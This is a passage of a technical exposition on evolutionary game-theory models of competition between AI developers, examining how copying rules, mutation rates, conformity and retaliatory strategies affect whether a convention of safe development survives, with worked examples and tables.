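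The second condition of Antal and colleagues fails in the standard biological model, where individuals reproduce in proportion to a fitness that rises linearly with payoff, because selection there depends on the ratio of two fitnesses. *Fitness-based models and pairwise comparison models of evolutionary games are typically different* (2015) warns against treating these two kinds of model as interchangeable. It is the journal version of the proof that only exponential fitness matches the Fermi rule.

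In the AI race, the choice of copying rule matters most for a lone safe developer. If developers pick whom to copy in proportion to earnings, a safe developer surrounded by unsafe ones earns nothing in the simplified payoff table, so nobody copies it and a safe takeover is impossible at any setback risk below 1. When the small payoffs from each round are included, a safe takeover among six developers is likelier than an unsafe one only if the setback risk is above 0.88. Under the Fermi rule, that threshold is 0.82 at every β.

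McAvoy and colleagues defend exponential fitness by deriving it from a few assumptions, one of which is that giving everyone the same extra payoff should not affect who wins. This is debatable for companies, since a lead of 10 over a rival that earns 20 probably impresses competitors more than the same lead over a rival that earns 1,000. If developers do think in ratios, the Fermi rule overstates how easily a lone safe developer could win over an unsafe industry. The choice of rule matters little when a lone unsafe developer enters a safe industry. At p_r = 0.75, copying in proportion to earnings gives one unsafe developer among six a 26 per cent chance of taking over, close to the 28 per cent under the Fermi rule at β = 0.1.

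## Mutation: how often someone tries the other strategy

Imitation cannot produce the first unsafe developer in a population where every developer is safe, so the models add random changes of strategy, known as mutations. In AI development, a mutation might be a new company that replaces a departing one and brings its own rules, a new chief executive who reverses a predecessor's policy, or a team that skips a round of testing to see what happens.

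*How small are small mutation rates?* (Wu, Gokhale and colleagues, 2011) adds mutation to the Fermi rule. At each step, called a revision here, one developer is picked at random. With probability μ, the mutation rate, this developer switches to the other strategy regardless of payoffs, which is called a trial here. Otherwise it compares itself with a role model as before. At μ = 0.001, one revision in a thousand is a trial on average.

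### Jumps between conventions

Most published results on AI races assume that trials are extremely rare. The method comes from *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2006), which proved that as the mutation rate μ approaches zero, a population that learns by imitation spends almost all its time in states where everyone uses the same strategy. The time it spends with two strategies present is proportional to μ, and the time with three or more is smaller still.

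One can therefore ignore the mixtures and treat the population's history as a series of jumps from one convention to another. In each revision, a safe population starts a jump to the unsafe convention with probability μ × ρ, where ρ is the fixation probability of a lone unsafe developer. *Two timescales in stochastic evolutionary games* (2024) derives the same picture by measuring time in units of 1/μ steps, a scale on which a takeover looks instantaneous.

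Take six developers at a setback risk of p_r = 0.90, with s = 1.5 and β = 0.1. A lone unsafe developer takes over with probability 0.0025, and a lone safe one with probability 0.134. Over a long period, jumps in the two directions must be equally frequent, so

share of time safe × μ × 0.0025 = share of time unsafe × μ × 0.134.

The population is safe about 55 times as long as it is unsafe, or 98 per cent of the time. μ appears on both sides, so it cancels out.

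With more strategies, the calculation needs a table of jump probabilities between every pair of conventions. The long-run shares, called the stationary distribution, are those that another round of jumps leaves unchanged. Han and colleagues computed the strategy frequencies in their charts this way and describe the rare-mutation assumption as a numerical convenience. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) and *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) use the same method in models that add users, regulators or news media, again with β = 0.1 and populations of 100.

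Under this method, a reported frequency of "90 per cent unsafe" means that all developers are unsafe for 90 per cent of an endless sequence of conventions. It doesn't mean that nine developers in ten are unsafe at any one time, or that next year's industry has a 90 per cent chance of being unsafe. The method also explains why the charts often switch abruptly between safe and unsafe. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) proves that for certain sets of two or three strategies, the long-run rate of cooperation approaches either 0 or 1 as the population grows, because a large population spends most of its time in a single uniform state.

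### How rare is rare enough?

Wu and colleagues tested the approximation against the exact stationary distribution. They found that when two conventions compete, or when one strategy always earns more, the approximation holds if μ is small compared with 1/(N ln N), where N is the population size. That threshold is about 0.002 for 100 developers and 0.09 for six. If each strategy does best when it is rare, so that the two coexist, μ must be below roughly e^(−N)/√N, which is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ for 100 developers.

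These expressions show how the requirement grows with N, but they are not exact cut-offs. The proof also assumes that the population is large relative to β times the payoffs. Six developers are too few to meet that condition, but one can solve the exact equations for them instead. At p_r = 0.75, the rare-mutation method gives 99.3 per cent as the share of time that all six developers are unsafe. The exact share is 98.4 per cent at μ = 0.001 and 90.5 per cent at μ = 0.01. For most of the remaining time, a single developer is trying the safe strategy.

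The requirement is much stricter for coexistence because a mixture lasts so long. In the early race with 100 developers at p_r = 0.75, a trial of unsafe development ends after about 160 revisions on average, nearly always with the population back at full safety, so trials 1,000 revisions apart seldom overlap.

A mixture lasts far longer in the altered race where a safe developer collects the prize after its rival's setback. At p_r = 0.60, that race settles with about a quarter of developers unsafe. With 100 developers and β = 0.1, the population stays near that mixture for some 60 million revisions on average before chance makes it uniform again. The rare-mutation method works only if trials are further apart than that. At μ = 0.001, it wrongly predicts that everyone is safe practically all the time, because a complete unsafe takeover is so much less likely than a complete safe one. In the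 exact model, about a quarter of developers are unsafe almost permanently.

A published frequency near 100 per cent safe could therefore hide a lasting unsafe minority, so it is worth checking whether the strategies in a model can coexist. In the standard early race, they cannot. *Trust or Check?* is less clear. When Bashir and colleagues solved its equations for very large populations at an intermediate cost of monitoring, the share of developers providing safe AI rose and fell in cycles and did not settle at a uniform state. Wu and colleagues only speculate that their milder requirement extends to games with more than two strategies if no stable mixture exists.

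### Waiting for a takeover

If developers rarely try the other strategy, unsafe development takes an average of about 1/(μ × ρ) revisions to replace a safe convention. At p_r = 0.75, β = 0.1 and μ = 0.001, this is about 3,600 revisions for six developers and 200 trillion for 100.

Converting revisions into years requires an assumption about how often developers reconsider their approach to safety. In the next table, each of six developers does so once a quarter, for a total of 24 revisions a year. The figures come from the exact equations with p_r = 0.75, and the model starts from a safe convention.

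| Mutation rate μ | Average time between trials in the whole field | Average wait until all six are unsafe | Chance of this within ten years | Long-run average share of unsafe developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 42 years | 150 years | 6% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 4 years | 16 years | 43% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 5 months | 3 years | 99% | 79% |

Papers on AI races usually report the kind of figure shown in the last column, which hardly differs between the first two rows. But the chance of collapse within ten years is seven times as high in the second row as in the first. So although the mutation rate cancels out of the long-run share, it largely determines whether the safe convention outlasts the race.

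Nobody has measured μ for AI developers, but the table makes candidate values easier to judge. A rate of 0.001 implies that in a field of six companies, one departs from the prevailing approach to safety on its own initiative once in 42 years. Once every few years seems more plausible, given changes of leadership, new entrants and frequent product launches, and that would put μ at 0.01 or higher.

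For 100 developers, the simple formula overestimates the waiting time, but the wait is so long that its exact value hardly matters. At μ = 0.001, the exact equations give about 60 trillion revisions, compared with 200 trillion from the formula. At μ = 0.01, they give about 7 billion, nearly 3,000 times fewer than the formula. The gap widens because trials begin to overlap. A second or third developer may turn unsafe on its own before the first has switched back, and each such switch replaces an unlikely step of imitation. Even 7 billion revisions would take 100 developers more than 17 million years if each revised once per quarter.

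Black, Traulsen and Galla (2012), in *Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics*, point out that many biological arguments rely on stationary distributions. The mixing time is the time a population needs to approach that distribution from its starting state. With 100 developers at p_r = 0.75, an industry that starts safe would stay safe throughout any realistic race, even though its stationary distribution is almost entirely unsafe.

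One recent model of AI governance does include a deadline. In *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026), members of a community choose between an AI system that seeks their approval and one that audits its own actions for harm, while a shared pool of resources runs down. Even if the self-auditing system is favoured in the long run, it may not take over before the pool is empty. Lewis-Sandy shows that it succeeds in time only if the community is small enough, because the wait for a takeover grows with the number of people to convert.

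### When trials are common

A large population protects a safe convention only when developers rarely try the unsafe strategy. Frequent trials keep some unsafe developers in the population at all times, much as a committed minority would, and if there are enough of them, the population crosses the invasion barrier.

Balancing trials against imitation in a very large population gives the limit on μ for the early race at p_r = 0.75 and β = 0.1. At μ = 0.05, the safe convention survives, but about 11 per cent of developers are unsafe at any time. Above μ = 0.08, the convention no longer exists, and the population moves to a state in which most developers are unsafe, even without a chance event to start the process. If all trials are of unsafe development, the limit drops to just under 0.06.

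Trials in 8 per cent of revisions are enough to overturn the convention, even though the invasion barrier in this example is 40 per cent, because payoffs pull the population back only weakly when β is moderate, and the pull fades as the population nears the barrier. With quarterly revisions, 8 per cent means each developer tries the other strategy about once every three years. The convention can therefore collapse within years at a trial rate that is easy to imagine, although it would outlast the universe if trials were rare enough.

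Other games have similar limits. In one example in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010), a population of permanent defectors has a stable resting point while mutation is rare, but it disappears once the mutation rate passes about 0.005, so more experimentation removes a bad convention in that game.

More trials also pull the long-run shares towards an even split, since random choice favours neither strategy, but they never push the shares past it. Antal and colleagues, who proved that the risk-dominance threshold holds at every selection intensity, showed that it also holds at every mutation rate, provided trials in both directions are equally likely. In the table for six developers, the unsafe share falls from 99 to 79 per cent as μ rises but would stay above 50 per cent at any mutation rate. With two strategies, Han and colleagues' assumption that mutation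 is rare therefore cannot change which one they find to be more common.

With three or more strategies, the mutation rate might affect which strategies are more common than average. Antal, Traulsen and colleagues (2008) studied such games under weak selection in *Mutation—selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies*. They derived one condition for a strategy to be more common than average when mutation is rare and another for when it is frequent. At intermediate rates, a weighted sum of the two applies.

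Suppose the early race also includes the conditional strategy, which earns almost the same as Always Safe. At s = 1.5, Always Unsafe then makes up more than a third of the population at setback risks below 0.78 if mutation is rare, but only below 0.73 if it is frequent. A race with a setback risk of 0.75 would therefore count as favouring unsafe development only if mutation is rare. Under rare mutation, every share of unsafe developers from none to all counts equally, as in the risk-dominance test. Frequent mutation keeps the three strategies in roughly equal numbers, so only about a third of developers are unsafe, and safe developers still do fairly well at that share.

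### When one kind of trial is more common

So far, we have assumed that safe developers are as likely to try unsafe development as unsafe developers are to try safe development. In practice, the two rates could differ in either direction. A developer can skip precautions overnight, but one that has dismissed its safety staff needs months to rebuild the team. On the other hand, a serious accident or a government pilot scheme might lead unsafe developers to try precautions more often.

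Under rare mutation, the ratio of time the population spends safe to time it spends unsafe is the ratio of takeover probabilities multiplied by the ratio of safe trials to unsafe trials. For six developers at p_r = 0.90, a single safe developer is 55 times as likely to take over an unsafe population as a single unsafe developer is to take over a safe one. If developers try unsafe development ten times as often as safe development, the population is safe 5.5 times as long as it is unsafe. If they try it 55 times as often, the population spends half its time in each convention.

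The effect is much smaller when there are more developers. A tenfold bias towards unsafe trials raises the setback risk at which six developers spend half their time safe from 0.83 to 0.87. For 100 developers, that risk rises only from 0.781 to 0.783. Fudenberg and Imhof give a similar example with three strategies, each of them stable once everyone uses it. In a population of ten with equal mutation rates, the second strategy prevails 6 per cent of the time. If its users become a hundred times less likely to try anything else, it prevails 87 per cent of the time. In a population of 50, the same change leaves it below 1 per cent.

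The choice of strategies to include in a model can unintentionally introduce such a bias. In Han and colleagues' three-strategy calculation, a developer trying a new strategy is equally likely to pick either of the two not in use. When everyone is unsafe, both alternatives start out safe, but when everyone is Always Safe, one alternative is the conditional strategy, which also develops safely while nobody is unsafe. So only half of the trials in a safe population are of unsafe development, which doubles the odds in favour of safety. For six developers at p_r = 0.90, this cuts the long-run share of time spent unsafe from 1.8 to 0.9 per cent. In Han and colleagues' own population of 100, the doubling has a negligible effect except at the boundary between zones.

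Economists in the 1990s argued about biased mutation in a different theory of how conventions change. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) model players who usually choose the best reply to what others are doing or have recently done. One deviant cannot overturn a convention in such a model, because everyone else's best reply stays the same. The convention falls only if enough players make mistakes at about the same time.

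For 100 developers at p_r = 0.75, about 40 must try unsafe development at once to make it the best reply, while about 60 must try safety at once to overturn an unsafe convention. If each trial has probability ε, the two events have probabilities of the order of ε⁴⁰ and ε⁶⁰. As ε approaches zero, the second becomes vanishingly rare relative to the first, so in the limit the population is always unsafe. Economists call a convention that remains in this limit stochastically stable. Making one kind of trial ten times as likely as the other doesn't change the result, because a fixed factor can't offset a difference in exponents once ε is small enough.

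*Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) objected that nothing guarantees that the two rates differ by a fixed factor. Developers might experiment less in a convention that serves them well, and the two rates might approach zero at different speeds. If trials of safety have probability ε but trials of unsafe development only ε², overturning the safe convention has a probability of the order of ε⁸⁰, and the limit selects safety instead. A suitable choice of rates can therefore select either convention. The objection also applies at realistic rates. If 1 per cent of revisions in an unsafe population are trials of safety and 0.1 per cent of those in a safe one are trials of unsafe development, overturning either convention is about equally likely, with a probability of the order of 10⁻¹²⁰. Neither result would then describe what happens in an actual industry.

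In the imitation models used for AI races, a single developer trying the other strategy can start a takeover, so even a moderate bias in which strategy gets tried changes the long-run shares, as Fudenberg and Imhof point out. This bias matters less in large populations. *Monotone imitation dynamics in large populations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2008) gives conditions under which the population spends almost all its time in one convention as mutation becomes rare and the population becomes large.

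Mutation is most biased when developers using one strategy never try the other. *Comment on “Imitation processes with small mutations”* (McAvoy, 2015) extended the rare-mutation method to processes in which the population cannot get from every state to every other. Suppose developers who have abandoned precautions never try them again, because the staff and skills are gone. An unsafe convention, once reached, would then be permanent, and the long-run share of unsafe development would be 100 per cent at any setback risk below 1. But with six developers at p_r = 0.90 and μ = 0.001, the safe convention would last about 400,000 revisions on average, or about 17,000 years at one revision per developer per quarter.

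## Copying success or copying the majority

Under the Fermi rule, a developer compares only its earnings with a rival's. But developers may also follow or skip precautions because most of the industry does. A company that never sees its rivals' accounts can still read their safety policies, and its managers may find common practice easier to defend than their own estimate of the setback risk. This tendency to copy the majority, known as conformity, changes how many unsafe developers a safe convention can withstand. In some races it stabilises a convention that would collapse if developers looked only at payoffs.

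No published AI race model appears to include conformity. In the model by Balabanova and colleagues, for example, developers choose whom to copy based only on payoffs. The research on conformity uses general models of cooperation, so applying it to AI developers is an extrapolation.

### What counts as conformity

In payoff-based imitation, the chance that a learner copies a role model depends on both their payoffs. *On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs* (Cooper, Dyer and Mohanaraj, 2011) describes versions stricter than the Fermi rule. Under proportional imitation, the probability of copying is proportional to how much more the role model earns than the learner, and nobody copies a role model who earns less. Under "imitate the better", the learner copies any role model who earns more. Under "imitate the best", the learner copies the highest earner it can see.

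Conformist imitation depends on how many others use each strategy, not on what they earn. It is easily confused with random copying, because learners who copy at random also copy the more common strategy more often. If 60 per cent of developers are safe and each learner copies one at random, 60 per cent will still be safe on average. *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences* (Henrich and Boyd, 1998) calls this unbiased transmission. With conformist transmission, the majority would grow, say from 60 to 65 per cent. Copying is therefore conformist only if a learner's chance of adopting the majority's behaviour is greater than the majority's share of developers.

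*Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* expresses this in a formula. If x is the share of unsafe developers, a learner becomes unsafe with probability

x^f / (x^f + (1 − x)^f).

At f = 1 this equals x, which is random copying. At f = 2, a learner has a 31 per cent chance of becoming unsafe when 40 per cent of the industry is unsafe, and about a 1 per cent chance when 10 per cent is. Even at f = 1.1, the more common behaviour eventually takes over.

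Payoff-based imitation can also lead everyone in an industry to behave alike, so uniform behaviour doesn't prove conformity. *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* (Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2016) used simulations to show that even the S-shaped curve researchers usually take as evidence of conformity can arise without it. When a developer has only one rival, there is no majority to follow. The volunteers in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment tended to match their rival's previous choice, but they may have been retaliating.

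Conformity also differs from choosing the best reply to the current mix of rivals. Suppose 45 per cent of developers are unsafe in the early race with p_r = 0.75 and s = 1.5. Unsafe development then earns 0.291 B/W and safe development earns 0.275 B/W, so the best reply is to skip precautions. A conformist would still take precautions, because 55 per cent of developers do.

Some developers might follow the majority because matching it benefits them, for instance if customers expect a common safety certificate. *The evolution of zero-sum and positive-sum worldviews* models conformity in a similar way, by increasing each person's utility with the share of partners who agree with them. Such a benefit belongs in the payoff table, and a developer who receives it is better off for joining the majority, whereas a conformist imitator may be worse off and never check. *Effects of Conformism on the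 Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour* (Molleman, Pen and Weissing, 2013) uses a game that rewards matching as a stand-in for conformist imitation, since both push a population towards whatever is already common. The distinction matters for policy because a certificate that customers value also influences developers who care only about profit.

### Why anyone would copy the majority

Henrich and Boyd summarise an evolutionary explanation of conformity that Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson gave in 1985. In this 1985 model, people live in two habitats that favour different behaviours. Learning makes the better behaviour more common in each habitat, while migrants keep bringing in the worse one. Someone inclined to copy the common behaviour is more likely to end up with the better one, so natural selection favours that inclination.

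John Tooby objected that after a sudden change in the environment, the common behaviour would be outdated, and conformists would keep it in place. Henrich and Boyd responded with simulations in which environments also varied over time. Conformity still evolved under a broad range of conditions, broader than the range that favoured relying heavily on learning from others. In *Why People Punish Defectors* (Henrich and Boyd, 2001), they combined conformity with a tendency to copy the most successful, and argued that even weak conformity can stabilise the costly punishment of people who break a norm.

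According to *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals*, the majority is a good guide only if individuals choose better than chance and independently of one another. AI developers who watch the same few leaders hardly choose independently. Tooby's objection also applies to them, because a new shortcut can change the payoffs of an AI race within months. At p_r = 0.60, unsafe development earns more whatever the others do, so a safe convention survives only because conformists give up income to follow the majority.

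### Does conformity help cooperation?

Two groups of researchers appear to disagree about this. Both studied the prisoner's dilemma on networks, where players interact with and copy only their neighbours. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1, a defector facing a cooperator earns somewhat more than 1, and all other payoffs are zero.

Peña, Volken and colleagues (2009), in *Conformity Hinders the Evolution of Cooperation on Scale-Free Networks*, gave every player a mixture of the two rules. At each revision, a player picks a random neighbour as a role model. With probability 1 − α, the player uses proportional imitation. With probability α, it uses a conformist rule, copying the role model's strategy only if a majority of its neighbours use it, and with a probability that rises with the size of that majority. They simulated 10,000 players, half of them cooperators at the start, with α between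 0 and 0.5.

On a ring, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, conformity increased cooperation by helping cooperators form clusters. Scale-free networks have a few "hubs" with very many neighbours, while most players have few. Without conformity, these networks are unusually good for cooperation, but conformity removed most of that advantage when players had an average of eight neighbours and α was 0.2 or more. The level of cooperation was then similar to that on a ring.

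This happens because of the hubs. Peña and colleagues add up a player's earnings from all its neighbours, so a hub usually earns more than they do and rarely copies them. When a hub defects, its neighbours copy it, leaving it few cooperators to exploit, and its earnings fall until it copies a cooperating neighbour. A cooperating hub earns more as its neighbours copy it. Conformity interrupts this process because a hub now also follows the majority of its neighbours, however little they earn. Cooperators usually become less common early in a simulation, so many hubs are surrounded by defectors and defect too. In one run with α = 0.1, the largest hub started as a cooperator, switched to defecting after about 100 steps, and soon had no cooperating neighbours left.

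Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Conformity enhances network reciprocity in evolutionary social dilemmas*, reached the opposite conclusion. They made a fixed share of players permanent conformists and let the rest follow the Fermi rule. On a square grid without conformists, cooperation died out once a defector's payoff against a cooperator exceeded 1.037. With enough conformists, cooperators dominated up to a payoff of about 1.5. Conformists smoothed the borders between cooperating and defecting regions, which gave defectors fewer places to invade, and players following the Fermi rule then expanded the cooperating regions. Both types of player were necessary, because a population of conformists alone was as likely to end in defection as in cooperation.

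Szolnoki and Perc also found a benefit on scale-free networks when they divided each player's earnings by its number of neighbours. Hubs then have no income advantage for conformity to take away. With total earnings, conformity made almost no difference or did slight harm, because a conformist hub that defects has defecting followers and so keeps defecting. The two articles therefore agree on the direction of the effect when they count earnings the same way. Peña and colleagues also found some benefit on sparse scale-free networks, with an average of four neighbours and α below 0.3.

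Han and colleagues' averaged payoffs are closer to Szolnoki and Perc's accounting. But real developers probably notice total success, so a company that leads in twenty markets is more prominent than one that leads in two, even if both earn the same per market. If so, the version that uses total earnings is the better guide wherever some developers compete in many more races than others.

For an established safe convention, the starting mix of strategies matters more than the accounting. Both sets of simulations begin with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, so they test whether cooperation can spread. When Peña and colleagues varied the starting mix on scale-free networks, conformity could help cooperators who began in the majority but clearly harmed those who began in the minority. Raising the starting share of cooperators from 45 to 55 per cent could reverse the outcome. The effect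 of conformity also depends on who conforms. Szolnoki and Perc (2016), in *Leaders should not be conformists in evolutionary social dilemmas*, found the most cooperation when the conformists were players with few connections, and the least when they were hubs.

### A barrier close to one half

In a large population where everyone can meet everyone else, the effect on the AI race is simple to calculate. Suppose developers give equal weight to the payoff gap, in units of B/W, and to the difference between the two strategies' shares. If x is the unsafe share, safe developers' lead in payoffs is [(1 − 2q) − (1 − q)x]/2 and their lead in numbers is 1 − 2x. The tipping point is where these two leads add up to zero:

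[(1 − 2q) − (1 − q)x]/2 + (1 − 2x) = 0,

which gives

invasion barrier = (3 − 2q)/(5 − q).

For s = 1.5, this changes the barrier as follows.

| Setback risk p_r | Barrier, payoffs only | Barrier, half conformist | Safe share needed to overturn an unsafe convention, half conformist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | none | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

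Conformity moves the barrier towards one half from either side. At p_r = 0.60, a safe convention that the first defector would otherwise overturn can withstand up to 41 per cent of developers defecting at once. At p_r = 0.90, conformity lowers the share of developers who must defect at once to overturn the safe convention from 82 per cent to 56 per cent. It also protects an unsafe convention. If developers looked only at payoffs at p_r = 0.90, an unsafe industry would turn safe once about 18 per cent of its members did. With conformity, 44 per cent are needed, so a regulator trying to reform the industry would have to win over more than twice as many.

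The protection applies whether or not a convention is worth having. With equal weights and s = 1.5, safe development is stable at any setback risk above zero, including risks below 0.33, where developers would earn more if everyone cut corners.

Equal weights give conformity more influence than payoff. In a wholly safe population at p_r = 0.75, a lone defector trails by 0.125 in payoff and by 1 in share, so the conformist term is eight times as large as the payoff term. One could instead divide the payoff gap by the largest difference between any two entries in the payoff table, as Peña and colleagues do for the prisoner's dilemma. The barriers would still rise with setback risk, from 0.36 at a risk of 0.60 to 0.48 at 0.75 and 0.60 at 0.90.

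A smaller weight may not be enough to protect a safe convention. If conformity has weight α and payoffs have weight 1 − α, the safe convention is stable only when

q < 1/2 + α/(1 − α).

α must be above 9 per cent at p_r = 0.60 and above 20 per cent at p_r = 0.50. According to *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors*, Thomas Morgan and Bill Thompson reached a similar conclusion with a different model, in which people's preferences for particular behaviours tended to outweigh conformity unless conformity was strong. Nobody has measured α for AI developers. The participants in *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity* followed the majority no more than random copying would predict.

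### Takeover by a single developer

Conformity makes it much harder for a lone developer to start a takeover, because that developer is in the smallest possible minority. In a population of six at p_r = 0.60, the first developer to skip precautions earns more than its rivals. Under payoff-based copying with β = 10, it converts the other five with probability 0.87. If the Fermi rule uses the half-conformist sum instead of the payoff gap, that probability falls to 0.03.

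Giving half the weight to conformity also halves the weight on payoffs, and the two changes have separate effects. Molleman and colleagues separate them by comparing conformist learning with a benchmark in which the same amount of learning is random. The table shows a similar comparison for six developers at p_r = 0.75, again with β = 10.

| What determines copying | One unsafe developer converts five safe ones | One safe developer converts five unsafe ones | Ratio |
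|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs at full weight | 0.28 | 0.002 | 150 |
| Payoffs at half weight, no conformity | 0.25 | 0.02 | 12 |
| Payoffs and shares at half weight each | 0.004 | 0.0003 | 12 |

Halving the weight on payoffs barely changes the chance of an unsafe takeover but makes a safe one about ten times as likely. Adding conformity then cuts both chances by a factor of 66. Molleman and colleagues found that conformity obstructs the spread of cooperation between groups in the same way. When a cooperator joins a group of defectors, both payoffs and conformity favor switching to defection, so cooperation cannot become established. They conclude that conformity hinders the evolution of cooperation but can preserve it where it already exists.

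They also describe the effect of conformity on coordination games as marginal. The early race at p_r = 0.75 is a coordination game in a large population, and conformity moves the barrier only from 0.40 to 0.49. But the chance of takeover can change much more than the barrier does, because conformity makes every step toward the barrier less likely.

The last two ratios in the table are equal because the conformist terms cancel. The ratio depends on the safe developers' total advantage over all mixed populations. When k of the Z developers are unsafe, the conformist part of that advantage is proportional to (Z − 2k)/Z. In a population of six, this falls from +2/3 at k = 1 to −2/3 at k = 5, and the values for all k sum to zero. Only the payoff terms are left, so risk-dominance still determines which takeover is more likely. In a large population with s = 1.5, the threshold stays at p_r = 0.78,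 which is also where conformity leaves the barrier unchanged. The conformist terms cancel for any number of competitors per race because they do not depend on payoffs.

The cancellation requires developers to add the two considerations together before deciding. Suppose they instead use one rule at a time, as in Peña and colleagues' mixture, and toss a coin at each revision to decide whether to compare payoffs or shares. Each switching probability is then the average of two Fermi functions. Multiplying these averages no longer adds the exponents, so conformity changes the ratio of unsafe to safe takeover probabilities. With β = 10 for both rules, an unsafe takeover among six developers at p_r = 0.75 is 37 times as likely as a safe one. It would be only eight times as likely if the conformist half of the revisions were random.

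In races between two developers, this coin-toss version does not change the risk-dominance threshold. At the threshold, swapping safe and unsafe developers reverses both the payoff gap and the share gap, so a takeover by unsafe developers remains as likely as a takeover by safe ones. With three or more developers per race, the payoff gap no longer has this symmetry, so conformity could move the threshold.

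Under the exact copying rules that Peña and colleagues use, risk-dominance can have no bearing on which convention takes over. Their players never copy a lower earner when comparing payoffs, and never copy a minority when conforming. In a population of six with a setback risk of p_r = 0.90, a lone unsafe developer earns less than the others and is outnumbered, so nobody ever copies it. The same is true of a lone safe developer in an unsafe population. Both takeovers therefore have probability zero, even though safe development is risk-dominant. Whichever convention the industry starts with would last until several developers changed course together.

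### A few conformists or a little conformity in everyone

In these calculations, every developer is partly conformist. An industry might instead contain some developers who always copy common practice and others who always pursue profit, as in Szolnoki and Perc's model. They note that in a well-mixed prisoner's dilemma that starts with an even split between cooperation and defection, defection takes over completely if fewer than half the players are conformists. If most players are conformists, the conformists may settle on either strategy.

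The AI race at p_r = 0.60 behaves similarly if developers follow their rules without error. Suppose 40 per cent of developers are conformists and the industry starts out safe. Once a few developers defect, the 60 per cent who follow profit gradually become unsafe too. Unsafe development is then the majority practice, so the conformists also adopt it. If 60 per cent are conformists, the profit-followers still defect, but they remain a minority and the conformists stay safe. The industry is then permanently 40 per cent unsafe. Safe developers earn 0.30 in units of B/W, while unsafe ones earn 0.48, and the conformists stay safe only because they don't compare payoffs.

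## Conditional safety, and invaders that cheat only once

Most of the calculations so far have tested a convention of Always Safe (AS) developers against Always Unsafe (AU) invaders. But an evolutionarily stable strategy has to withstand every other strategy, and developers have more than these two. For example, they can play safe but retaliate when a rival skips precautions, or skip precautions just long enough to get ahead. Adding either strategy can change whether a safe convention is stable, even if the setback risk and the speed gain stay the same.

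### Retaliation in the early race

In Han and colleagues' model, a developer playing the Conditionally Safe (CS) strategy starts safe and then copies its rival's previous action. This rule is called tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where it protects cooperation well because a defector gains in one round and then meets defection in all the others.

In the early race, CS resists AU no better than AS does. At an unsafe pace of s = 1.5, both are stable against AU above a setback risk of p_r = 0.67 and risk-dominant above 0.78. In the first round, the CS developer advances one step and its unsafe rival advances one and a half. Both then advance at the unsafe pace, so the CS developer stays half a step behind until the end, and whoever finishes first gets the whole prize. Retaliation reduces the unsafe developer's income from sales during the race, but that income hardly matters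 in an early race, and retaliation does not affect the prize.

With the earlier figures (p_r = 0.6 and a detection probability of 0.5), an unsafe developer earns about 60.5 per round against either kind of safe rival. The AS rival earns 1.8 and the CS rival only 1.5, because the CS rival also skips precautions and can no longer be sure of getting the whole market when outsiders catch the unsafe developer. In their study of incentives, Han and colleagues note that this differs from most models of reciprocity and cite it as a reason to look for other remedies.

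The result depends on a half-step lead winning the whole prize. If rivals who finished within a step of each other shared the prize instead, an unsafe developer would earn about q/2 against a CS rival, where q is the risk-adjusted speed. CS would then be stable whenever q is below 1. At s = 1.5, the risk threshold would fall from 0.67 to 0.33, which removes the dilemma zone. AS developers would gain nothing, since they are 33 steps behind when an unsafe rival finishes. Retaliation can therefore protect safety in a short race if a close second still gets a good share of the market.

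### Retaliation in the late race

In the late race, the prize is too distant to matter, and retaliation affects most of what an unsafe developer earns. With b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and no detection, two safe developers earn 1 each per round. Before allowing for setbacks, two unsafe developers earn 2 each, and an unsafe developer facing an AS rival earns 2.4 to the rival's 0.6. A CS developer facing an unsafe one skips precautions after the first round, so both earn about 2.

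In the payoffs that Han and colleagues published, CS is risk-dominant over AU when

1 + 2 > (1 − p_r) × (2 + 2), that is, when p_r > 0.25.

AS needs a setback risk above 0.64. Universal safety earns developers more than universal corner-cutting only when the risk exceeds 0.50. Between 0.25 and 0.50, imitation therefore favours caution even though developers would earn more if they all cut corners. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should promote risk-taking in this part of the late race, the opposite of their advice for the early race.

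This conclusion relies on an omission in the payoff matrix. By the model's own rule, the probability of a setback is proportional to the share of rounds in which a developer skips precautions. A CS developer who retaliates for nearly the whole race should therefore face nearly the full p_r. The matrix multiplies the AU developer's earnings by (1 − p_r) but leaves those of the retaliating CS developer whole. If both face the risk, the condition becomes

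1 + 2(1 − p_r) > 4(1 − p_r), that is, p_r > 0.50.

| Condition in the late race | Published payoffs: p_r above | Retaliators also face setbacks: p_r above |
|---|---|---|
| CS is risk-dominant over AU | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Developers earn more if all are safe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AS is risk-dominant over AU | 0.64 | 0.64 |

With the correction, CS prevails over AU exactly where safety gives developers a higher payoff. Han and colleagues get the same 0.50 in a variant where one developer's setback also wipes out its rival's payoff, because the shared setback also multiplies the retaliator's payoff by (1 − p_r).

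The correction matters even more when several developers compete. In a five-developer race, a CS developer retaliates if anyone skipped precautions in the previous round. With b = 6, the value Han and colleagues use for that case, the published formula makes CS risk-dominant above 0.17, but safety gives a higher collective payoff only above 0.83. Including the risk that retaliators take raises the threshold for risk dominance to 0.83 as well.

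Some of the case for promoting risk-taking still holds, because detection can also make developers more cautious than is good for their joint earnings. If outsiders detect unsafe work in 30 per cent of rounds, AS is risk-dominant when the setback risk is above 0.34, but universal safety is worth more to developers only when that risk is above 0.45. This gap between the two thresholds appears once detection exceeds about 18 per cent.

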